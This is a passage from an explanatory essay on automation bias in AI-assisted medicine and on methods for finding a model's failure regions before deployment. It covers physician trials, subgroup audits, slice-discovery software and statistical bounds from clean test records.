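Doctors in other experiments did better than this, though they still abandoned some correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions. They answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

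In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, and the physician adopted the right answer in 110 of them (64%). In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 (35%). Physicians were nearly twice as likely to switch when the model was right. These counts imply that the model alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians did better with the model than without it, but would have done better still by always copying it.

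The sources had a large effect on which errors got through. Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. In those 15 decisions, the physicians had looked at the evidence before accepting the model's answer, and the evidence misled them. The numbers are small, though, and a physician who was already wavering may have been more inclined to read a source as supportive.

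Explanations can also help people resist errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They recovered from a wrong AI answer 27.5% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 47.5% of the time when they also saw a language model's explanation. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning. It is harder to check whether a medical source applies to a patient, even when the source is accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

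Some studies report that people abandon right answers much less often, but they divide by a different total. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a study of fatty deposits in neck arteries, found that 33 of 800 readings by junior doctors (4.1%) were right without AI and wrong with it.

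These percentages include all the readings where the model was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Counted that way, the 17 abandoned answers in Chanda and colleagues' experiment are only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. A low percentage may therefore mean only that the model was seldom wrong during the study. At a hospital where the model was wrong three times as often, the same doctors would probably give up about three times as many right answers.

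The errors can also be concentrated in a few patients. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists working with a model missed a carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings of slides that contained one. The model was also wrong in 19 of these, and all 19 came from six cases. In four of the six, pathologists had found the carcinoma when they read without the model. An average over all 312 readings would hide this small group of cases, where the model seems to have led pathologists to miss carcinomas they could find on their own.

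Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a time limit on half the images. Participants didn't abandon correct estimates more often under the limit, but when they did abandon one, their new estimate was further from the truth. More experienced participants relied less on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

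### Whether it helps to answer first

Human-first reading is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a set of techniques that make people think about a case before they can rely on a machine. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help but found no overall benefit. In the last block, the human-first group got 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the model's answer first. Human-first reading should protect people from automation bias, because someone who has already listened to a heart has their own view to defend. Some participants may instead have taken the model's later answer as a correction, though the study didn't test this.

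Other evidence favours having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Experienced primary care physicians resisted its errors better than medical students. But even the physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, especially if it came with an explanation.

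The difference may arise because the heart-sound model gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal", while the skin tool explained its reasons in fluent prose. A doctor who reads a persuasive account of a rash before looking at it may notice only the features the account mentions, and a single word gives much less direction. If this is right, having doctors examine the case before they see the model's output would be more useful with a chatbot than with a model that produces a score, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

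*From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which American physicians used a version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own diagnosis. *AI Consilium* reports that both arrangements improved on conventional resources. So a hospital can't assume that having doctors diagnose first will catch a model's errors, but there are other reasons to do it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time. It also records what doctors would have decided alone, which a hospital needs to know to tell whether the model is helping them.

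### Training doctors to expect errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors who had been taught how language models fail would resist bad advice from one. The trial enrolled 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

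Doctors offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the three flawed cases account for all of it, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop among those who read the flawed advice may have been closer to 40 points.

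The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice made doctors do worse than they would have without AI.

The effect may also reflect ordinary misinformation rather than automation bias. Doctors might have followed the same wrong recommendations just as readily from a textbook or a colleague. The trial can't rule this out, because everyone knew the advice came from ChatGPT. Adding a group that received the same errors under a colleague's name would help settle the question.

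The right remedy depends on why doctors accept a model's wrong advice. A warning about machines might help if doctors trust machines too much, but if they believe any plausible medical claim, they need a way to check claims. A misdiagnosed patient is no better off in the second case, and the hospital has still introduced a new source of misinformation by using the model.

The group then tried to reduce the problem in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, an accuracy rating for each recommendation and a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Doctors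 who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 to 13.9.

The researchers tested the cues together, so the trial doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well outside the experiment, because the researchers inserted the errors by hand and there was no reason for the three rating models to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes its own mistakes, other models often make the same ones, so the light could be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

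### When patients' outcomes contradict the model

Doctors might find a model's errors if they could see what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

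The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
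| **First experiment (105 physicians)** | | |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 |
| **Second experiment (118 physicians)** | | |
| Patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 0 | 0 |

The physicians helped make the labels look true by following them. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. Anyone comparing those totals would think the AI was right. A physician could find the mistake only by comparing recovery rates among treated patients, which were roughly 70% in both groups (about 19 of 27 and 12 of 17).

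Even this comparison is weak evidence. With so few patients, the difference is uncertain by about 28 percentage points either way, so a physician who initially trusted the labels could reasonably still believe in a moderate difference. Vinas and colleagues accept that deference may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental.

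The second experiment is harder to excuse. The average physician would have seen about 16 of 23 treated "high sensitivity" patients recover, and about 5 of 7 untreated ones, which doesn't support a rating of 67.6. But no group of physicians worked without labels, so the AI may not be responsible for the belief that the drug worked. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. The AI's effect shows in the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

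This is discouraging for hospitals that expect staff to discover a model's failures through experience. The physicians got feedback within seconds on every patient, which is far better than what a radiologist gets. They may still have needed someone to add up the results.

### Call workers who overrode a faulty score

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped much better with a faulty model. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates the risk in each report from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or above, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. A software fault then corrupted some of the model's inputs, often replacing real values with zeros, so the tool displayed some wrong scores.

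De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated what the scores should have been. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low because of the fault, compared with about 30% of the rest. Their extra concern was justified, since more than half of the underrated reports they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

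They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool wrongly marked as mandatory to investigate, compared with 66% of all the reports it marked that way. They did take the tool into account, though. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58%.

These workers had information, time and experience that the physicians in the experiments lacked. They had heard the call, and they had time to look up the family's history in the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Schlicker's participants had little more than the recording that the model was supposed to have classified, and Vinas's physicians had only a label and their patients' outcomes.

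The workers' most important advantage was probably that they had independent information. A worker who had heard an alarming call and read about previous injuries would want an investigation whether the screen displayed a 12 or an 18. Workers could therefore correct the error without noticing that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, but might instead have trusted the display and stopped reading the original records.

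The study examined past decisions, so it can't isolate which of these advantages mattered. The fault was also easier to notice than some, because it corrupted data that workers could check elsewhere. If a model misreads a faint tumour in a good scan, the radiologist has no correct record to check it against, although earlier scans or a physical examination may help. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers hired after the tool's introduction may not develop the same judgement.

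### Learning where a model errs

A person with no independent information could still override a model's errors by learning when to expect them. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a model's *error boundary* as the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. The paper uses an online game to study how people learn this boundary.

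Players saw a series of objects and a model's verdict on whether each was defective. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could also press a button to get the right answer, which earned nothing. They had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when the model was wrong. If the model is right with probability *p*, accepting makes money on average when 4 × *p* is greater than 16 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 80%.

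Most players improved when the model's errors followed a simple rule. In one game, the model was wrong only about small circles. One player first learned to distrust the model on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, then made another mistake on a red one. After that, the player worked out that colour didn't matter and made no more mistakes. Players earned less when it took two rules rather than one to describe the errors, or when the objects had more visible features.

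Errors that didn't quite fit a rule were much harder to learn. In one version, the model was wrong about 85% of the objects that matched a description and 15% of the others. The best strategy was still to reject the model's answer for matching objects and accept it for the others, since accepting it for one of the others earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. But only about half of the players made the right choice on a typical round, and they barely improved with practice. These results also exclude the lowest-scoring quarter of players, so they may overstate how well people learn.

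A radiologist faces a harder problem than this, because nobody tells them after each scan whether the model was right, and there may be no short description of when an image-reading model fails. Strange errors are the worst case, because a person can't learn to watch for a trigger they can't see. Showing users the model's record on similar cases might make up for some of this missing experience.

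What people learn about a model's errors can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues report that in one of their earlier experiments, an update made a model more accurate but made its users perform worse. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 scans right, and its 100 errors are all on the scans of women with breast implants. The radiologists have learned this, so they read those 100 scans themselves, getting 80 right, and accept the model's answer on the other 900. Together they get 980 right.

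The manufacturer then releases a version that gets 940 right. It is now wrong about only 20 women with implants, but also about 40 women without them. If the radiologists carry on as before, they get 80 of the first group right and 860 of the second, or 940 in total. The hospital then makes 40 more errors than it did with the old version, even though the model makes 40 fewer. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers try to avoid new errors on cases where users have learned to trust the model, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

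### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors who recognise a model's error may still hesitate to overrule it. The Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research with mock juries. In one hypothetical case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When an AI had flagged the bleed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, the figure was 78.7%. In both cases, jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had also found nothing wrong.

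This gives doctors a reason to agree with the model whatever it reports. If a radiologist dismisses a warning about a real cancer, that warning will be evidence in any lawsuit, whereas following a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary test. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that doctors will order more scans and examinations to protect themselves. In the first section's table of 10,000 women, the model flags 198 who don't have cancer, and all of them will be called back if the radiologist is afraid to overrule it.

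Jurors were less likely to find against the doctor when they heard how often the AI made mistakes. A hospital that has measured how often its model raises false alarms can therefore help its staff defend a reasonable decision to disagree with it. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce doctors' legal risk, if they have time.

The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and to require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Such a shield would reduce clinicians' legal risk when they overrule a model, but it could also do so when they follow one without checking its output. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. A law that protected clinicians only when they had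 examined the case and recorded their reasons would preserve more of the incentive to check the model.

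## Searching for failure regions before use, and what a clean test record shows

When staff have to discover a model's weak spots on the job, its errors can harm patients, and staff often miss the weak spots anyway. A developer or hospital can instead search for failure regions before use, by testing the model on stored cases with known answers. Search methods differ mainly in how much the searcher must already suspect. Someone who thinks a model may fail on women with breast implants can count its errors on those women. Without a specific suspicion, the searcher first needs a way to identify possible failure regions.

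### Counting errors by subgroup

In a subgroup audit, the searcher lists groups that might matter, such as age bands, hospitals, types of scanner or subtypes of a disease, and counts the model's errors in each. This takes almost no technique, but the searcher has to think of each group and have records of which patients belong to it.

Medical datasets often lump together cases that a doctor would distinguish. A "lung cancer" label, for example, can cover tumours of different textures in different parts of the lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*. A model may do badly on an unlabelled subtype while its average performance stays high.

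One of their examples is a model that found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. A radiologist sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The model had found only 91.1% of the 81 "cervical" fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only an eighth of the total.

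An expert listing the subtypes can omit an important one, and new treatments can make the list obsolete. The records may also lack what the auditor needs. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have. In a later study of hip fractures, the Adelaide team couldn't audit the model by patients' race or X-ray machine because they had no data on either.

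Combinations of attributes are also hard to test. Ten attributes with three values each define 59,049 possible groups, far more than the number of cases in most medical test sets. An auditor can test a model on old men and on scans from portable machines, but will rarely have enough scans of old men from portable machines to test the combination.

### Reading through the errors

An auditor who doesn't know which groups to list can look for what the model's mistakes have in common. Oakden-Rayner's team did this with a model for spotting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed-lung cases already had a drain.

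The team found that the model's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 obscured the model's worse performance on patients without drains, who most needed a diagnosis because they had not yet been treated.

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, combined subgroup counts with a review of individual errors. They tested a hip-fracture model on 200 hips with fractures and 200 without. Its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. The team found nothing alarming when they broke the results down by age, sex and fracture type.

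A radiologist then looked at all ten errors and noticed that patients with abnormal bones were overrepresented. The team went back through the 400 X-rays and found six such cases, with severe deformities or Paget's disease, a disorder of bone growth. The model was wrong about three of the six. These patients were 1.5% of the test set but accounted for 30% of the errors.

The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that people would easily see. The subgroup results didn't reveal this, because the model's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. AUC measures only whether fractures score higher than healthy hips, and a fracture can score higher than every healthy hip but still fall below the cutoff for an alert. The researchers suggest that the broken pieces may have lined up to form a smooth curve like the one in a healthy hip, but they accept that they can't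 establish this from a single error.

Three errors in six cases is weak evidence, because the true error rate for abnormal bones could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The radiologist also picked the group after seeing the errors, and any ten errors are likely to have something in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that the audit is meant to discover possible problems, not to prove them statistically. That seems fair, as long as somebody then tests the suspicion on more X-rays of patients with Paget's disease.

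Someone who reads only the model's wrong answers will also miss right answers that it reached by a shortcut. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, propose counting these as errors too. Their example is a model that recognises skin cancer from a surgeon's ink marks on the skin. It may diagnose every marked patient correctly, but it will be little help to a patient no surgeon has examined yet.

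### Grouping errors with software

Reading errors one at a time takes a lot of an expert's attention, and the expert may miss patterns in them. *Slice discovery* software searches for these patterns automatically by finding groups of similar cases, called slices, on which the model does badly.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known program of this kind. It first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists. Domino's embeddings come from networks trained on images paired with text, so a photograph of a bird at night and the words "bird at night" have similar embeddings.

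Domino then clusters the images using their embeddings, the true answers and the model's answers, so images in the same cluster tend to look alike and the model tends to get them wrong in the same way. A setting controls how much weight the errors get relative to visual similarity.

Domino describes a cluster of images by averaging their embeddings and subtracting the average for the class that most of them belong to. It then compares the difference with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the best match. In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers, one for how birdlike an image is and one for how dark. If the birds that the model missed average (5, 4) and all birds average (5, 1), the difference is (0, 3). The word "night", at (0, 1), scores 0 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, while "bird", at (1, 0), scores 0. Without the subtraction, "bird" would have scored 5 and "night"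 4, so Domino would have returned "bird", which doesn't distinguish the missed birds from other birds.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew of a slice of the data on which the model did badly. The settings covered photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed almost two-thirds of the slices, even though each corresponded to a concept that people had already named. The researchers warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security.

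The software can group errors only by features that the embedding represents. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If one of those differences causes errors, the affected cases may be scattered across the embedding.

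Shortcuts are easier to find this way, because a model that relies on a chest drain has to represent the drain internally. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied a simple clustering method to the collapsed-lung model's internal features, drains appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method found nothing useful in a set of bone X-rays.

### Whether people can use the groups

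Someone still has to look at a slice and work out what is wrong with it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well 15 computer science students could do this. The model detected everyday objects, such as trains and broccoli. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described in writing the kind of photograph the model seemed to fail on. Some groups came from Domino, some from a rival program, PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors.

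The researchers then found other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

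A group that was easy to describe was no more likely to reveal a real weakness. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs. This can happen because software designed to collect errors may leave out similar photographs that the model got right. If a model misses 10% of trains in any weather, and the dataset includes 200 photographs of trains in snow, the software might return exactly the 20 snowy trains that the model missed. Those 20 would suggest that the model can't cope with snow, even though it was right about the other 180.

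The students also disagreed with each other. The three students who saw each group gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Doctors looking at scans would know much more about their subject than this task required, but the relevant features would also be harder to see.

If radiologists wrongly believe that a model fails on dense breasts, they will ignore good advice about those patients. Before telling staff about a suspected failure region, a hospital should therefore test the description of that region on new cases, as Johnson and colleagues did.

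### Choosing which cases to check

Domino needs the correct label for every case, which can be expensive if a panel of specialists has to agree on each one. A hospital with 6,000 unlabelled scans and the money to check 600 has to decide which ones.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, use a *Gaussian process* to guide the choice. This is a statistical model in which similar cases have related scores, so that checking one case changes the estimates for others like it. The similarity between two cases is

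exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

where *d* is the distance between their embeddings and *h* controls how far the influence of a check reaches. The similarity is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The full method also takes into account how similar the model's answers to the two cases are.

Say every case starts with a score of 0. An expert checks one case and finds that the model was wrong, so the program sets that case's score to 3. An unchecked case with a similarity of 0.8 to the checked one gets a score of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and one with a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.3. The formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score)) converts these scores into estimated chances of error of 92% and 57%, which the program then adjusts slightly for uncertainty. An unrelated case stays at 50%. These percentages are far higher than most models' actual error rates, but they are good enough for deciding what to check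 next.

The program chooses cases in batches of 25, balancing a high estimated chance of error against variety. If it always chose the cases with the highest estimates, it could waste all the available checks around a few unrelated mistakes. When the checks confirm a failure pattern, the program lowers the scores in that area and moves on to others.

Nguyen and Nguyen tried several versions of the search on 15 sets of about 6,000 images. They counted a linked cluster of at least ten errors as a failure pattern. The best versions confirmed their first pattern after checking an average of 11% of the images, compared with 33% for random checking. After checking 20% of the images, the best version had found a third of the patterns, compared with 6% for random checking. A version that chose images only for variety did about as badly as random checking.

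That saves a lot of work, but experts had still not found two-thirds of the patterns after checking about 1,200 images. The search would probably be harder in a hospital, because rarer errors take longer to form a recognisable cluster. The models in these experiments were wrong on about 9% to 26% of the images, while the hip-fracture model was wrong on about 2.5%. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers defined failure patterns by closeness in the same embedding that guided the search. If the embedding doesn't reflect the cause of some errors, finding one of them doesn't help the program find the next.

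### Paying people to find confident errors

People can also look for failures by trying to fool the model. Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost built a system called Beat the Machine, which paid people to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong. It paid more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. A flat fee for each error would have encouraged people to submit borderline pages, which are the easiest to find. Confident errors are more valuable to discover because users already know to be careful about borderline cases. The participants found more errors than standard sampling methods did, and many more confident ones.

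A hospital could ask its radiologists to search the archive for scans that might fool a model. This would be most useful for rare conditions. If a condition appears in one scan in 20,000, a random sample of 3,000 scans has only a 14% chance of including it. A radiologist who has seen the condition can look up every past case and run them all through the model in an afternoon. Someone who thought of Paget's disease could have tested the hip-fracture model on dozens of patients who had it, instead of the few in the test set.

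This method needs people who can try the model freely and who know the right answers. It doesn't show how common an error is, because the searchers deliberately choose unusual cases. They could fool a model forty times whether its error rate was one in a hundred or one in a million. They also try what they expect to matter. They might test odd bones, old fractures and poor positioning, but an invisible flaw in the image won't occur to them, so they are least likely to find strange errors with subtle triggers.

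### Profiles of a language model's abilities

Language models handle so many kinds of question that listing subgroups of inputs is nearly impossible. Researchers have instead tried to describe a model's strengths and weaknesses and use that description to predict its failures.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that nobody could use this score to predict which problems it would get wrong, even if one was very easy and another very hard. They therefore wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, covering features such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and how unusual the question is. A language model uses the scales to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more.

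Running a model on 16,108 rated questions produces an ability level for each scale. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4.

In tests with 15 language models and 63 tasks, the ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on embeddings or on fine-tuning another model. The advantage was largest for new tasks and benchmarks, which matter most to someone about to use a model for an untested purpose.

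These profiles should work best for ordinary failures, where the question is too hard for the model. Strange errors have other causes. For example, shuffling the answer options made GPT-4.1 mini much less accurate in Ding's test, but these profiles would predict no change, because shuffling doesn't make a question demand more knowledge or reasoning.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail on them, with little regard for their subject matter. Saban collected results for 18 models on 2,664 tasks, kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model had failed, and sorted those into 25 clusters. For each model in turn, Saban built the clusters from the other 17 and tested how well they described the model left out.

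Fifty tasks chosen from across the clusters were enough to rank a new model's weaknesses fairly well. The ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.81, so about 90% of pairs of clusters were in the right order. With 50 random tasks, τ was 0.34, or about 67% of pairs. The advantage disappeared with larger samples. At 100 tasks, spreading them across the original benchmarks worked slightly better, and at 500, a different method recovered the ranking perfectly while Saban's reached a τ of 0.82.

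Saban also predicted which clusters a new model would mostly fail by assuming it would fail the same ones as the most similar earlier model. This gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of earlier models. A related method worked extremely well for six commercial models with plenty of test data, but was no better than guessing for Yi-34B, an older open model with less data. Both methods predict how a new model will do on familiar tasks, so these results don't show how any model will do on a task that nobody has tried.

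The clusters may also be hard to use. Most mix questions from several benchmarks, such as general knowledge and programming, because the same models fail on both. GPT-5.4 labeled each cluster from five examples. The students in Johnson's experiment often misdescribed a group of 20 photographs, so anyone planning to rely on these labels should first test them on new questions.

Developers may be able to save money by studying smaller models. *CritICL* (2026) compared how often different kinds of failure occurred in weaker and stronger models from the same family. The rank correlation was 0.91 for Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.88 for Meta's Llama models, so the most common kinds of failure in the small models were generally also the most common in the large ones. But developers can't tell which answers contain errors just from knowing that a model's typical mistake is, for example, a slip in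 arithmetic.

Reading a model's weaknesses from its internal state before it answers anything would take even less effort. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested this on three models that can read images. The researchers trained simple predictors on each model's internal state and found that it predicted the model's own weaknesses no better than the other two models' states did. The states may therefore reflect which tasks are hard in general rather than which are hard for a particular model. The predictors had little data to learn from, so the study could have missed information that is there. The finding does not cover signals about a single case, such as the model's stated confidence.

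Nor can any map of inputs fully capture run-to-run errors, since the same input goes wrong on one attempt and not on the next.

### What zero failures can show

After this search, a hospital may have a long test record with no failures of a particular serious kind, such as clearing a scan that shows an obvious tumour. The more cases the test included, the more reassuring this record is.

If a model fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

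(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. One failure in those 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The bound applies to the average over all cases. Here is what 3,000 clean cases show about smaller groups within them:

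| Group's share of cases | Clean cases in the group | Upper bound on its failure rate | Random cases needed to bound the group at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 30 | about 10% | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 63% | 3,000,000 |

The result for a 1% group makes sense if we imagine the worst distribution of errors. An average failure rate of 0.1% allows 3 failures in 3,000 cases, and if all of them fell on the same 30 patients, a tenth of those patients would be affected. (The 3/*n* shortcut breaks down for very small groups, so the last bound comes from the full formula.)

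A small group can also easily have a clean test record even when the model often fails on that group. If the model fails on 5% of women with implants, a test on 30 of them will show no failures about 21% of the time. An auditor who checks many groups will see some of these misleading clean records. Out of 100 groups of 30 patients, each with a true failure rate of 10%, about four would show no failures.

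A hospital that is worried about women with implants can collect 3,000 scans of such women, perhaps by pooling archives with other hospitals, instead of 300,000 random scans. This works only for groups that somebody already suspects. Subgroup lists, error reviews and slice discovery are therefore useful for deciding where to concentrate the testing, even though they miss a lot. For a failure region that nobody has thought of, the hospital has only the cases that happened to fall in its random sample.

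The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Three scans from each of 1,000 women provide less evidence than one scan from each of 3,000 women, because a model that misreads one scan of an unusual breast will probably misread the others. Slightly altered copies of the same image add even less evidence.

More importantly, the bound holds only for the population in the test. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried their hip-fracture model on 81 X-rays from Stanford, in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but with the cutoff chosen in Adelaide, the model found only 75% of the fractures, compared with 95.5% before. Fractures still scored higher than healthy hips, but many now scored below the cutoff. The researchers could raise sensitivity to about 97% by lowering the cutoff from 0.62 to 0.0001, which cut specificity from 100% to 88%. But they had to see the Stanford results first,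 and no number of extra X-rays from Adelaide would have revealed the problem.

The bound also applies to only one version of the model. If the manufacturer retrains it, the hospital can't count the 3,000 clean cases as evidence about the new version, which may fail on patients the old one got right. The hospital can run the same test again, but the test becomes less informative each time developers see the results and adjust the model to pass.

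### Limiting how strange a model may be

Humphreys' proposal to admit only models whose answers stay within a set distance of the truth, as experts judge it, looks like a way to rule out the worst failures altogether. If *g*(*X*) is the model's answer to an input *X*, the rule is that

distance from *g*(*X*) to the truth ≤ δ, for every possible *X*

where δ is a limit that the relevant scientific community agrees on. A model that calls a cube a box would pass, and one that ever calls a cube a hippopotamus would fail.

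The 3/*n* rule supports Rathkopf and Heinrichs' objection that testing can never establish this. After 3,000 cases without a radical error, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 100 women a year in a programme that screens 100,000. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also doubt that the proposal differs much from what developers already do, which is to test a model thoroughly and still be surprised by it occasionally.

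A weaker rule would avoid this objection. A regulator could require evidence that radical errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000, which a developer could provide with about 30,000 cases without a radical error. The test would be demanding but possible, although, like any average, it could miss a high error rate in a small group.

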